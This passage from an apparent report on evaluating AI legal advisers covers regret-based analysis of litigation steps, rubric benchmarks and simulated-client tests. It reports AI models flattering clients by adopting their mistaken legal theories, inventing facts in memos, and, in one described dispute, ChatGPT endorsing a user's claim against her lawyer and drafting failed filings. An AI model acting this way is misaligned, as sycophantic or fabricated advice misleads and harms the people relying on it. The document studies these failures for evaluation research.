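The caterer's motion could also have nuisance value. Suppose she has spent her $5,000 to file it, and the two sides can still settle before the hotel's lawyers start on their response. If they wait for the ruling, she will get $46,000 on average, and the hotel will pay that plus its lawyers' bill for opposing the motion. Splitting the difference evenly gives her $46,000 plus half the bill. After subtracting her $5,000, she beats the original $50,000 settlement only if the hotel's bill would be more than $18,000. If it would be $10,000,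 she nets $46,000, and the hotel can ignore a threat to file because filing would leave her worse off.

### Keeping options open

A litigant can reconsider at every stage. Economists analyze such choices with a theory they developed for financial options, which give the holder the right, but not the duty, to do something later. Cornell (1990) applied the theory to lawsuits in *The Incentive to Sue*. Grundfest and Huang (2006) developed it further in *The Unexpected Value of Litigation*, where they compare a lawsuit to a commercial research project that managers can expand, delay or abandon as results come in.

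Suppose a plaintiff has a 30% chance of winning $100,000 and the whole case would cost her $40,000. If she has to commit to the full cost at the start, she loses $10,000 on average. But suppose she can first spend $10,000 on discovery that will show whether she is going to win, and pay the other $30,000 only if she is. The suit is then worth 0.3 × ($100,000 − $30,000) − $10,000, or $11,000, which is $21,000 more than before because she can stop after discovery.

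Grundfest and Huang show that any suit, even one that loses money as a single bet, can support a believable threat if the information revealed during the case is likely to be surprising enough. For some suits, the threat works when uncertainty is low or high but fails in between. An important limit for judging a single motion is that their model fixes each side's spending in advance, so the opponent cannot respond to a strong move by hiring more lawyers.

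A later model by Grenadier and Grenadier, in *The Valuation of a Dynamic Litigation Process*, treats filing a lawsuit as buying an option on a further option. In the model, court delays may lead to more filings, even though delays make cases more expensive.

The option view also improves the caterer's choices. She has been comparing filing now with never filing, but she could wait. Suppose a deposition that she plans to take anyway will show how strong her motion is. There is a 20% chance that the motion will turn out to have even odds and an 80% chance that it will turn out to be hopeless, which averages out to the original 10%. If the deposition goes well, she files, and filing is then worth 0.5 × $100,000 + 0.5 × $40,000 − $5,000 = $65,000. If it goes badly, she settles for $50,000 as before. Waiting is worth 0.2 × $65,000 + 0.8 × $50,000, or $53,000. That is $3,000 better than never filing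 and $12,000 better than filing today. (The hotel might pay less after a bad deposition, which this ignores.)

An irreversible step can therefore hurt a party even if nothing bad happens immediately. When the Oregon manufacturer left jurisdiction out of its first motion, it gave up the right to raise that defence later. Any estimate of what the motion was worth should subtract the value of that right.

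According to Huang's *Lawsuit Abandonment Options in Possibly Frivolous Litigation Games*, psychological experiments suggest that people often overvalue options and spend too much to keep them open. An adviser who tells a client to preserve every conceivable objection may be making the same mistake.

### Lawyers' own interests

Most models of litigation have only two players, but lawyers make many of the moves. Gilson and Mnookin, in *Disputing Through Agents*, start with two people dividing $100 without lawyers. Each must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to disclose everything relevant or hide the damaging facts. If both disclose, each gets $50. If both hide, each spends $15 to extract some of the other's secrets and ends up with $35. If only one hides, the one who hides gets $70 and the one who discloses gets $15.

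Each client does better by hiding, whatever the other does, so they both hide and both end up with $35. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The two clients will probably never meet in court again, so neither has much reason to build trust. But their lawyers may face each other many times and have reputations to protect. Gilson and Mnookin argue that a client can commit to cooperating by hiring a lawyer known for it.

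They also explain that this can go wrong when a client presses a cooperative lawyer to cheat once, or when the two lawyers prolong the fight because it suits them both. Shavell finds that lawyers who bill by the hour have a reason to go to trial too often, while those who take a percentage of the winnings have a reason to settle too often.

The caterer's case shows how far a lawyer's interests can differ from the client's. A lawyer who bills by the hour earns $5,000 from the motion that costs the caterer $9,000. Suppose instead that her lawyer takes a third of whatever she wins and pays for the trial himself. He would spend $20,000 on a trial for an average fee of about $16,700, so he would rather settle for almost any amount. She pays nothing for the trial and keeps two-thirds of the money either way, so she should refuse any settlement below $50,000.

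An AI adviser does not bill a litigant for a motion, which removes one reason to recommend filing it. But it may also lack a lawyer's reputation for cooperating. If thousands of litigants use the same model, opposing lawyers might learn what it tends to recommend and bargain accordingly.

### Regret

Here, *regret* is the expected value of the best available step minus that of the step the adviser recommended. If the caterer's only choices are to file now or never, the advice to file has a regret of $50,000 − $41,000 = $9,000. If she can also wait for the deposition, the best available step is worth $53,000 and the regret is $12,000. An evaluator who overlooks the best step will therefore rate bad advice too highly.

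Unlike the feeling people have after things turn out badly, regret here does not depend on the result. If the judge grants the motion, the caterer ends up with $95,000 after costs and will probably be delighted, but the regret is still $9,000, because the motion was a poor bet when she filed it. Regret cannot be negative, and the best step always has a regret of zero.

A self-defeating step is a locally valid step with a regret above zero, and the size of the regret measures how serious the mistake is. With only the two original choices, the regret from filing is $15,000 − $60,000 × q when the chance of success, q, is below 25%. At 24% it is $600, which is too small to call a blunder given how rough the estimates are. Above 25%, filing is the better choice, and the regret comes from not filing. At 40%, an adviser who tells the caterer to do nothing costs her $9,000. Evaluators can therefore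 use regret to judge inaction, such as letting a settlement offer lapse.

Regret can also measure the damage from a series of steps. The evaluator calculates each step's regret assuming the client makes the best possible choices afterward. The sum of these regrets, averaged over the ways the case could go, equals how much worse the client does by following the adviser throughout than by making the best choice every time. Six steps that each lose $1,500 on average may not look alarming individually, but together they cost the client $9,000, as much as one bad motion.

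### Objections

An adviser often needs to know only whether a motion's chance of success is above or below the break-even point, which for the caterer is 25%. The 10% figure is uncertain, but if every plausible estimate is between 5% and 15%, the caterer should not file. If the estimates run from 15% to 35%, the model does not settle the question, and an evaluator should not mark either answer wrong.

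Shavell assumes that litigants see a case solely as a financial matter, which is clearly false for many of them. Shavell later discusses a company that fears one defeat will attract more lawsuits and a plaintiff who wants to expose the defendant to public scrutiny. *Pre-Trial Bargaining and Litigation* treats having one's "day in court", if one wants it, as part of a fair process.

A client can at least use the model to work out what such a wish will cost. Suppose the caterer wants a public ruling that the hotel broke its promise. The motion has a 10% chance of producing one, so she would have to value the ruling at $90,000, on top of the damages, to make up for the $9,000 loss. A trial has a 50% chance of producing one and is worth $20,000 less than settling, so she should skip the motion and go to trial if she values the ruling at more than $40,000. This approach doesn't work when a client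 can't put a dollar value on what she wants, as in a fight over custody of a child. An evaluator can then confidently judge only steps that leave the client worse off in every way she cares about.

Finally, real opponents are not perfectly rational. They get angry and, as the arbitration experiment suggests, overrate their chances. This is a serious problem for a model that assumes rational play at every later stage, but backward induction can use any forecast of the opponent's behaviour, whether from theory, court records or experiments with AI bargainers. Suppose the hotel's managers might panic when they receive the motion and immediately pay $70,000. Filing would then be worthwhile if the chance of panic were above 37.5%. An adviser who recommends the motion for this reason should have some evidence that these managers panic easily.

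The dollar values are the least reliable part of the method. The ranking of the choices is often more reliable, and an evaluator can check it by varying the figures. Suppose the motion has a 5% to 15% chance of success, and a failed motion leaves the caterer with a 35% to 45% chance of winning at trial. With an even split and only the two original choices, the regret from filing ranges from $1,750 to $16,750, so filing is a mistake across the whole range. But if she bargains so weakly that she gets only her minimum, the figures most favourable to filing make it $1,250 better than settling. A test that used her case would therefore have to specify how the hotel bargains.

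## The case for grading by expert rubric

An experienced litigator would be wary of the caterer's motion without needing a formula. She would read the whole email chain before attaching it, see the partner's doubts further down, and look for another way to prove when the hotel signed. Lawyers learn to avoid mistakes like this by making them or by watching colleagues make them. Supporters of expert rubrics want to build that knowledge into the test.

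Specialists know all six mechanisms described earlier, so they could write a criterion for each. For the Oregon manufacturer, the criterion might require the adviser to object to jurisdiction in the first motion or explain why the objection does not apply. For Maria, it might forbid any payment or acknowledgment until the adviser knows when she last paid. A grader using that criterion would have failed her adviser's letter without estimating any probabilities. Because the specialists write their criteria before anyone sees how a case turns out, luck does not affect the score.

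Some evidence suggests that choosing the criteria takes an expert. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, had an AI model propose criteria for four legal and business reviews and compared the proposals with rubrics written by senior professionals. The full set of proposals covered 88% of the experts' criteria, but coverage fell to 35% when a program picked 60 proposals for each task. The program simply favoured proposals that resembled many others, so a better program might close much of the gap.

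### Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark

The most prominent test of this kind is the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), which the legal AI company Harvey released in May 2026. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 tasks in 24 areas of law, with more than 75,000 criteria, about 60 per task.

Each task imitates a partner at a law firm giving work to a junior lawyer. The agent receives an instruction of about fifty words and a folder of documents, some of them irrelevant. It can open documents, search the folder, run code, and write, check and edit its draft. When it hands in the document, AI graders mark each criterion as pass or fail.

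In one task, a company is about to be sold for $458 million. Some of its contracts contain change-of-control clauses, which give the other party new rights if the company gets a new owner. The agent must find these clauses, assess the risk to the sale and write a memo for the deal team and the board. The rubric has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues. For each issue, four to nine criteria cover the facts, the severity of the problem, the money at risk and what the client should do.

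The agent completes a task only if it passes every criterion. The *all-pass rate* is the share of tasks it completes. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report identifying eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, because either of the missing risks could change the deal.

*Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026), published three weeks after the launch, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest all-pass rate, at 7.1%. GPT-5.5 scored 2.1% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.8%. Agents that checked a draft and then revised it scored 1.5 percentage points higher on average. That is a large difference when the best score is 7.1%, but it may arise because stronger models revise more.

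Scores have risen since then. In July, Harvey (2026) reported 11.7% for Claude Opus 5. On November 19, Gemini 4 Argon ranked first with 27.1% on a private set of 120 LAB tasks run by the testing company Vals AI (*HLAB-Vals-1.1*, 2026). With so few tasks, the standard error on that score is about 4 points, so its lead over the next four models, which scored between 23% and 25%, is weak evidence that it is better.

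A different system, OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2, leads the *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* from another testing company, Artificial Analysis, with a score of 20.8%. Artificial Analysis gives no credit for a task if the document contains a made-up statement that would mislead the reader on a point of substance. The two companies also use different graders and software, so their scores are not comparable with each other or with Harvey's.

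Harvey sells AI tools to lawyers, and its valuation recently reached $11 billion, according to LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026). It also trains its own model on tasks and rubrics built like LAB's. Harvey therefore has a commercial interest in how people measure legal AI, and in a test that treats legal work as producing documents, which is what its software does. The public release lets outsiders inspect many of the tasks and rubrics. Vals AI and Artificial Analysis provide another check, but both rely on private tasks that Harvey wrote.

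### The arithmetic of all-pass grading

If an agent has a 94% chance of passing each of 60 criteria, and the criteria are independent, its chance of passing them all is 0.94^60, or about 2%. To pass all 60 on half its tasks, it would need a nearly 99% chance of passing each one.

Real agents do much better than this calculation predicts. The July figures in the table come from Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), and the prediction assumes that every task has 60 criteria.

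| Tester | Leading model | Criteria passed | Predicted all-pass rate | Actual all-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 93.6% | 2% | 14.2% |
| Vals AI, November 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 96.3% | 10% | 27.1% |
| Artificial Analysis, version 1.1 | Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 3% | 20.8% |

The errors must therefore cluster in some of the tasks. An agent that overlooks a change-of-control clause will fail all the criteria about that clause, and some tasks are harder than others. The three results are roughly what one would expect if each task had about 30 independent criteria instead of 60.

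The all-pass rate depends heavily on the length of the rubric. With nine independent criteria instead of 60, the agent that passes 94% of them would complete 57% of its tasks. An agent with an all-pass rate of 27% on LAB may therefore be doing better work than one with a rate of 43% on a test with short rubrics.

All-pass grading also makes mistakes in the rubric more serious, because a single criterion that no agent can meet will fail every agent on that task. Harvey recently removed 17 such criteria from the private tasks, according to Vals AI. They could have made as many as 17 of the 120 tasks impossible to pass.

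A bigger problem for judging advice is that every criterion counts equally. An agent fails a task if it gives the client ruinous advice or if it leaves a figure out of a summary, so the all-pass rate doesn't show how many failures would have hurt anyone.

### Criteria for accuracy and criteria for strategy

Many of the criteria in LAB concern accuracy. Karkehabadi and colleagues quote one, from a rubric of 73 criteria, which requires that the "Executive Summary includes total contract value of $43.2 million". In the change-of-control task, the agent must notice that a licence stops being exclusive once the company changes hands. Other criteria in that task require more judgment about how severe each risk is and what to do about it. These are closer to strategy, but they still concern a memo the partner has already decided she wants.

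Litigation does not appear to be a special weakness on LAB. Gemini 4 Argon passed 96.2% of the criteria in litigation tasks, almost exactly its average for all tasks. It may be good at litigation strategy, or the criteria may seldom test strategy.

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test by researchers at Vals AI, excludes strategy by design. It has 413 questions about US law, each with a model answer and an average of nine grading criteria. Practising lawyers wrote and reviewed the questions, spending about four hours on each. An agent can search the web and a database of court decisions, and it fails a question if it misses any criterion or cites a source that cannot be verified.

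Claude Opus 4.8 came first with an all-pass rate of 42.9%, although it earned 85.4% of the available marks. The average all-pass rate across all 13 models fell from 41.8% on questions with six or fewer criteria to 15.2% on those with thirteen or more. This benchmark gives more weight to the criteria that matter most, so it can partly separate serious failures from trivial ones. About 41% of the failures involved one of the top-weighted criteria, such as the central legal conclusion.

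One of the published questions concerns a Virginia haulage company that leased two refrigerated trailers. Both broke down after four months and the manufacturer went bankrupt, but the lease says the haulage company must keep paying whatever happens. The question is whether it can stop paying and whether the leasing company is responsible for the trailers, which a lawyer can look up. The haulage company would probably also like to know whether to threaten to stop paying in the hope of a discount, but Drozdov and colleagues exclude questions like that because they have no single correct answer.

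PLawBench, a Chinese benchmark, does include strategy. Shi, Liu and colleagues (*PLAWBENCH*, 2026) recruited 39 legal experts to help write its 850 questions and about 12,500 rubric items. The items fall under six headings, including "Procedural & Strategic Awareness". GPT-5.2 had the best overall score, 69.67%, but Shi and colleagues report their main scores by type of task, so strategic awareness has no score of its own.

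Two parts of PLawBench bear directly on self-defeating steps. In the consultation tasks, a member of the public tells a muddled story that leaves out important facts, and the model earns marks by asking about them. A similar rubric could reward an adviser for asking Maria when she last paid. In the drafting tasks, models often showed what Shi and colleagues call "blind compliance", drafting the lawsuit a client asked for even though the client had no right to sue or had picked the wrong court. Those are legal errors, since the court would reject the case. But the models made them because they did what the client asked without considering whether the client should do it, and that could also produce self-defeating steps.

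RedlineBench comes closest to testing strategy, although it concerns contracts, not lawsuits. To build it, the AI data company micro1 and the law firm Crosby had lawyers negotiate software contracts in four turns. In each turn, one side "redlined" the draft, marking the changes it wanted. The lawyers then wrote criteria based on the changes they thought most important.

Only about a quarter of these criteria concern legal correctness. A third cover whether the model followed its client's business instructions, such as a budget limit. The remaining 41% concern strategy: whether the model pushed too hard or conceded too easily, whether the other side could accept its proposals, and whether it wasted time on trivial changes.

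GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 50.5%. Every model did worst on the opening turn, when it had to decide for itself which parts of a clean draft to challenge. GPT-5.5 scored 30.3% on that turn and between 55% and 59% on the later ones. The lawyers agreed with one another most about the opening turn, so the low scores there are unlikely to reflect only differences of taste.

The models also accepted far too many of the other side's changes. They accepted 80% to 99% of the changes the lawyers considered acceptable, but refused only 6% to 50% of those the lawyers thought they should refuse. All four models scored above 80% on the criteria for closing deals, but micro1 warns against reading this as skill, because a model can pass many of those criteria by agreeing to everything.

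RedlineBench shows that lawyers can write criteria for strategy and that current models often fail to meet those criteria. This is good evidence for grading by expert rubric, at least for decisions on which experienced lawyers agree.

### Can AI graders apply the criteria?

A lawyer could not realistically mark 75,000 criteria for every new model, so AI models do it, but they don't always agree. *Designing Efficient Verifiers for Legal Agents* (Trivedy, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2026), a joint project by Harvey and the software company LangChain, compared how several models graded an agent's work on 40 LAB tasks with 2,348 criteria. GPT-5.5 agreed with Claude Opus 4.7 on 95.7% of the criteria. The cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 was much too lenient and passed 48.4% of the criteria that Opus failed.

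Agreement of 95.7% leaves about two and a half disputed criteria per task. Gemini 4 Argon, which leads Vals AI's results, misses slightly more than two criteria per task on average. Among the best agents, the choice of grader may therefore matter about as much as the agent's remaining mistakes. However, Trivedy and colleagues graded an older agent's work, and weaker work may contain more borderline answers. Vals AI and Artificial Analysis each average the verdicts of several graders, which reduces the effect of any one grader's quirks but does not remove errors they all share.

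Small grading errors also add up. If a grader wrongly failed 1% of criteria at random, a perfect answer would pass all 60 only 55% of the time.

An AI grader's agreement with human lawyers matters more than its agreement with other AI graders. On Legal Research Bench, the AI grader matched the majority view of three attorneys on 87.4% of the criteria they checked, while pairs of attorneys agreed on 83.4%. This comparison slightly favors the AI, because the majority view of three people is steadier than one person's view. Still, it suggests that an AI grader can be about as reliable as a lawyer on questions with objective answers.

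The evidence for AI graders is weaker on other kinds of task. In the PLawBench consultation tasks, the scores Gemini 3 Pro gave had a correlation of 0.86 with those of human experts, but the scores GPT-5.1 gave had a correlation of only 0.47. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly. *SoK* (2026), a review of automatic graders for legal answers, finds that several rubric benchmarks report only how well AI graders agree with each other, or publish no agreement figures.

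A criterion about a $43.2 million total is simple to check, but deciding whether a lawyer conceded too easily takes some of the same judgment the test is supposed to measure.

### When the best advice is not to file

Suppose an evaluator turns the caterer's case into a task like those in LAB. The partner asks for a motion for summary judgment, and the folder contains the contract and the emails. A sensible rubric would require the correct legal standard, a clear argument and evidence of when the hotel signed. The best evidence is the email chain, and an agent that attaches it passes every criterion but leaves the client $9,000 worse off on average. An agent that returns a short note advising her not to file has not written a motion, so it fails nearly every criterion.

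Supporters of rubrics can fairly reply that the lawyer can add the criterion "advises against filing and explains the danger in the emails". The evaluator can also change the instruction to ask what the client should do. For a well-known trap, these changes may be enough.

But the lawyer has to see the trap first, because a grader cannot apply a criterion that is missing from the rubric, as Karkehabadi and colleagues point out. LAB has already had this problem with accuracy. In the current results from Artificial Analysis, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 passes 96.0% of the criteria, more than any other model in the top fifteen, yet its documents contain an average of 1.68 seriously misleading inventions per task. The testers had to add a separate check to penalize these inventions. A missed opportunity to settle is harder to catch, because it leaves no false statement that someone could find by comparing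 the document with the folder.

The new criterion may also be wrong if the facts change slightly. For example, if the hotel is certain to get the emails anyway, a rubric that requires advising against filing would penalize the slightly better answer. Even when the criterion is right, an agent could pass by advising every client against every motion, as the models in RedlineBench passed many criteria by accepting every change. A fair test would need a second case in which the caterer should file.

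The other side's reply is harder to handle. RedlineBench has four turns, but the model starts each one from a draft that lawyers produced. If it concedes something important in the first turn, later drafts don't include that concession, so the model never has to deal with the consequences.

An evaluator could try to write a rubric for every position the negotiation might reach. Suppose the agent makes four moves and the opponent has three plausible replies after each of the first three. Even if the agent had only one sensible move each time, there would be 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 positions. At the four hours lawyers spent on each question in Legal Research Bench, writing the rubrics for one case would take 160 hours, and a real opponent could still do something nobody had planned for.

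Rubrics also work best when the agent already has the facts. In LAB, the folder contains everything the agent needs, however well hidden. Maria brought no folder, and she had no reason to mention the date that decided her case. A rubric can give an adviser credit for asking about it, but someone still has to play Maria and answer. DLawBench, which also uses rrubrics, simulates the client.

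## The case for testing with a simulated client

Maria asked her AI adviser how to show good faith, assuming that she should pay, and it answered without finding out whether the collector could still win in court. Supporters of simulated clients think bad strategy often starts this way, so they want tests in which the adviser has to ask for the facts.

People without legal training leave out facts that matter. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LexPilot*, had 16 students look at real civil cases for two minutes each, then write to a legal assistant from memory as if they were the plaintiff. The eight law students included 86.6% of the key details, while the other eight included 68.1% in messages that were nearly as long. The sample is tiny. A real plaintiff also remembers her own dispute better than these students remembered the cases, but she still has to guess which details matter.

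The researchers also gave three leading AI models accounts with essential details missing. The models told the user about the gap only 4% to 7% of the time, and predicted a verdict anyway 34% to 41% of the time.

In the PLawBench consultation tasks, Shi and colleagues instruct the model to write at least 25 questions and to probe for unfavourable facts that the client may be hiding. A good score therefore doesn't show that the model would have asked such questions without being told to. No client answers the questions, so the model never has to follow up an evasive reply or revise its view.

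### How DLawBench works

*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), by a separate team, is a test built around those missing answers. It uses 461 published court cases, 264 of them Chinese and 197 from US federal courts. Legal annotators divided each case into about 12 facts and wrote each fact twice, once as the client believes it and once as the court found it. For Maria, one pair might read "I owe the collector $3,000" and "The time limit for suing over this debt has passed." On average, the court rejected or corrected the client's version of 69% of the facts in a case.

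An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, plays the client. It sees only the client's version, and its instructions are to believe that version and to share a fact only when the adviser asks about the topic. (In J1-ENVS, an earlier test from *Ready Jurist One* (2025), the simulated client works through a list of prepared questions, so the adviser mostly answers.)

The adviser starts with a sentence or two from the client and the name of the country whose law applies. It can send the client up to ten messages and must then write a legal memo. Its instructions are to treat the client's account as what the client believes and to watch for omissions. A panel of up to three AI judges then compares the conversation and the memo with the court's version.

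Each client comes in four versions, which share the same facts but differ in manner. Cooperative clients are organised and answer clearly. Dependent clients are anxious, go off topic and wait for guidance. Withdrawn clients distrust the lawyer and say as little as possible. Adversarial clients are blunt and insist on their own view of the case.

The judges produce five scores, each between 0 and 1. GPT-5.5 did best of the 26 models.

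| Score | What it measures | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fact coverage | Share of the facts that the memo discusses, in either version | 0.837 |
| Inquiry | Share of the experts' questions that the adviser asked | 0.576 |
| Fact resolution | Share of the facts that the memo gets right, going by the court's version | 0.583 |
| Issue resolution | Share of the experts' legal points that the memo addresses | 0.541 |
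| Fidelity | Share of the memo's claims that the conversation or case facts support | 0.934 |

The main score for legal reasoning is the average of fact resolution and issue resolution. GPT-5.5 scored 0.562, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.440, and LegalOne-8B, a small model specialised in law, came last with 0.076.

These models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and current ones would probably score higher. LexPilot offers some evidence on later models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Even after questioning a simulated client, the models it tested predicted verdicts about 24% worse on average than when given complete accounts.

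### The injured worker

In one Chinese case, a factory worker signed a settlement for 4,000 yuan the day they left hospital. Six months later, an official assessment found a disability that entitled them to much larger benefits. The worker tells the adviser that the agreement must be invalid because the factory pressured them, and that the factory should pay the difference.

The appeal court rejected the invalidity theory but revoked the agreement as grossly unfair. On August 3, 2009, the factory had applied for official recognition of the injury as work-related. The next day the worker, who did not know about the application, signed away the right to that recognition and to a disability assessment. An adviser could discover this by asking who applied, when, and whether the worker knew.

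The choice of legal theory matters because Chinese law sets a one-year limit for revoking an agreement like this. A lawful, punctual and well-drafted claim that the agreement is invalid could still be self-defeating if the year runs out while the worker pursues it. Even if revocation succeeds, the worker must then claim the benefits separately, minus the 6,927.92 yuan that the factory had already paid.

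When a dependent client brought this case to Olmo-3-32B-Think, the model built its memo around invalidity and missed the events of August 3 and 4. It also misstated the settlement as 40,000 yuan. Comparing the memo with the conversation could reveal the wrong figure but not the wrong theory, because the theory came from the client.

### The disputed bonus

Olmo is a fairly weak model, but the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 made a similar mistake with a dependent client who wanted a larger year-end bonus. The client said the employer had paid an accountant's bonus for what was really a deputy finance manager's job.

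The model used eight of its ten turns, and its questions covered the employment contract, the performance rules, the job change and the salary records. Its memo scored 0.950 on fact coverage and a perfect 1.000 on fidelity, but only 0.100 on fact resolution and 0 on issue resolution.

The memo treated the dispute as one about unpaid wages and an unauthorised change of position. It discussed deadlines and how to preserve evidence, and it described a figure on a pay slip as strong evidence that the employer had admitted the debt. But the client first needed to show that a contract or policy promised the bonus, and that the job title determined its size. A related company may also have been the legal employer for part of the period. The memo gave these problems too little weight, so a client who followed it might have filed a timely, well-documented claim that would probably fail.

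A grader who had only the conversation and the memo might well have been impressed.

### Sycophancy or ignorance?

Zhang and colleagues see the bonus memo as an example of *legal sycophancy*, which means adopting the client's untested account or legal theory and building professional-looking support for it.

Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree* describes a real dispute in which this may have happened. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim with Nippon Life, the insurer now suing OpenAI. When she later asked her lawyer to reopen the settlement, he refused because she had signed a release. She showed his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and it said yes. According to Nippon's complaint, ChatGPT then drafted her motion to reopen the case, and dozens of other filings followed. The court denied the motion.

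In DLawBench, a memo with high fact coverage but low fact resolution is a sign of sycophancy, because it repeats the client's story without correcting it. A memo that repeated the entire story would cover every fact but get only about 31% of them right. GPT-5.5's gap between the two scores averages about 0.25, compared with 0.85 in the bonus memo.

But ignorance of the law could produce the same gap. A model that doesn't know a court can revoke a grossly unfair settlement may repeat the worker's theory because it knows no other. Zhang and colleagues argue that the models are not simply ignorant, but the gap alone can't show whether they are right. The gap is also a poor way to compare models. LegalOne-8B has a gap of only 0.10 because it discusses so few facts that it has little chance to get them wrong.

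Stanford Law School proposes a better test, which gives a model the same facts and task twice but has the user hint at the answer she hopes for in only one run. A model that lacks the legal knowledge should be wrong both times, whereas a sycophantic one will give a worse answer when the user hints. The tester then changes a fact that should matter, such as whether the user signed the release, to check that the model doesn't just give the same answer regardless of the facts.

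*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment in medicine. Nine models diagnosed 1,391 cases, and a simulated patient then insisted on a wrong diagnosis without reporting any new symptoms. On average, the models adopted the patient's diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when that diagnosis was close to the right one. The second rate was 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 15.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

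Each model had already given its own diagnosis from the same symptoms, so ignorance alone can't explain these changes. Agreement with the patient doesn't explain all of them either, because the models switched to a third diagnosis in another 19.5% of conversations. A patient who expressed only vague doubt also got the models to change their diagnosis more often than most patients who named a disease.

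Legal tests have an extra complication because a client's belief can be evidence. If the worker says that the factory applied pressure, that may be true. *BASIL* (2025) points out that a model that changes its answer may be responding sensibly to new information. A legal test should therefore vary the client's theory that the agreement is invalid, which adds no information about what happened, and keep the client's account of the signing the same.

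Testers could also vary who holds the theory. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that models gave in more often to opinions that began "I believe" than to those that began "They believe", and that a user's opinion could suppress knowledge the model had. If an adviser rejects the invalidity theory when it comes from the worker's cousin but accepts it from the worker, it probably knows enough law but is deferring to the client.

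The newest models may be less sycophantic, based on recent benchmark results cited in *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026). But the paper also describes a study of an AI agent that screened sales leads. When the company's records contradicted a sales representative with a stake in the outcome, the agent nearly always believed the representative.

AI legal advisers can also trust misleading documents. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) altered legal texts to point towards wrong answers, and found that models tended to trust them even when told they could disregard misleading material. Larger models were more prone to this. A simulated client could present the same problem by bringing a misleading letter from the other side.

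Taking a side can distort advice too. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) had two models summarise 200 Swiss judgments from the viewpoint of a judge, a prosecutor or a lawyer for one of the parties. The summaries tended to favour the assigned side, even when the instructions asked for balance. The effect was modest, with one model's summaries written as a party's lawyer scoring about half a point higher on a ten-point scale of bias than those it wrote as a judge. Lawyers normally select helpful facts for a brief, but a client deciding whether to settle also needs to hear about the weaknesses in their case.

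Clients can't be relied on to notice any of this. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), a study of personal advice, AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Participants who discussed real conflicts with a sycophantic model became more convinced they were right and more eager to use it again. An evaluator who let the simulated client grade the adviser might therefore reward sycophancy.

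### Dependent and withdrawn clients

The models in DLawBench gathered less information from dependent and withdrawn clients than from cooperative ones, and their legal reasoning was worse. Adversarial clients lowered performance much less, perhaps because a client who argues at least reveals what she thinks. A test with only cooperative clients would therefore overstate the models' ability.

One withdrawn client complained that an online post about suspected child abuse had violated a child's privacy and reputation. The client gave short, evasive answers about whether the post masked the child's face or named the child, and whether the authorities had confirmed the abuse. Kimi-K2.6's memo stated that the post showed the child's face and real name and that the abuse report was false, rather than recording these points as unknown. It then recommended demanding deletion, an apology and damages.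 The memo scored 0.818 on fact coverage and 0 on both fact resolution and issue resolution.

Some of the drop with difficult clients may be unavoidable, since even an excellent lawyer learns less in ten questions from someone who barely answers. The leaderboard includes no human lawyers, so it can't show how much of the drop is avoidable. But Kimi-K2.6 could have told the client that the claim depended on three missing facts instead of filling the gaps with guesses.

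This weakness matters most for people like Maria, who have no lawyer and may not know what to mention. Clients who rely on the adviser to lead the conversation are also unlikely to notice when the adviser leads them in the wrong direction.

### How realistic are the clients and judges?

Zhang and colleagues checked the simulated clients by showing people with legal backgrounds four anonymous excerpts from the same case and asking them to match each one to one of four manners. The participants matched 96.9% of the excerpts correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. The manners are therefore easy to tell apart, but this doesn't show that real clients behave like any of them.

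Legal experts also checked the AI judges on 422 rubric items. The judges agreed with the experts' majority view on 95.5% of them, while pairs of experts agreed on 89.4%. This is good evidence that the inquiry and issue resolution scores are reliable, but the experts checked no other scores. The sign of sycophancy has less support because it depends on fact coverage and fact resolution.

Simulated clients may also be easier to deal with than real ones, which is another reason for caution. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in a customer service benchmark and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulated customers were too cooperative, gave too much information at the start and rarely objected to the agent's mistakes, so agents looked more successful than they were with people. On a 100-point index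 of realism, the best simulator scored 76.0 and people scored 92.7.

In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated users overstated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on the hardest ones. An evaluator therefore can't correct for the error by subtracting the same number of points from every score.

DLawBench's withdrawn and dependent clients probably reduce the problem of excessive cooperation. But its clients believe everything they say, and their manner doesn't change during the conversation. Real clients sometimes lie, and they may open up once they trust the adviser.

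### The limits of the court record

The annotators usually chose a client whose position the court had at least partly rejected. This makes the test good at catching advisers who believe the client too readily, but it may also reward advisers who doubt everything the client says. The facts that the client and the court agree on provide some protection, because an adviser loses marks for getting them wrong. A fairer test would also include clients whose legal theories are right. Whether an adviser should override a client who insists on a bad theory is a separate question about whose interests count.

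The court's version also contains knowledge the client could not have had. A second expert checked that an adviser could discover or reasonably infer each correction from the undisputed facts. This check helps with events and documents, but not with uncertain rulings. In the injured worker's case, the first court treated the settlement as voluntary. An adviser who expected the settlement to stand would have been right about that court but still scored badly.

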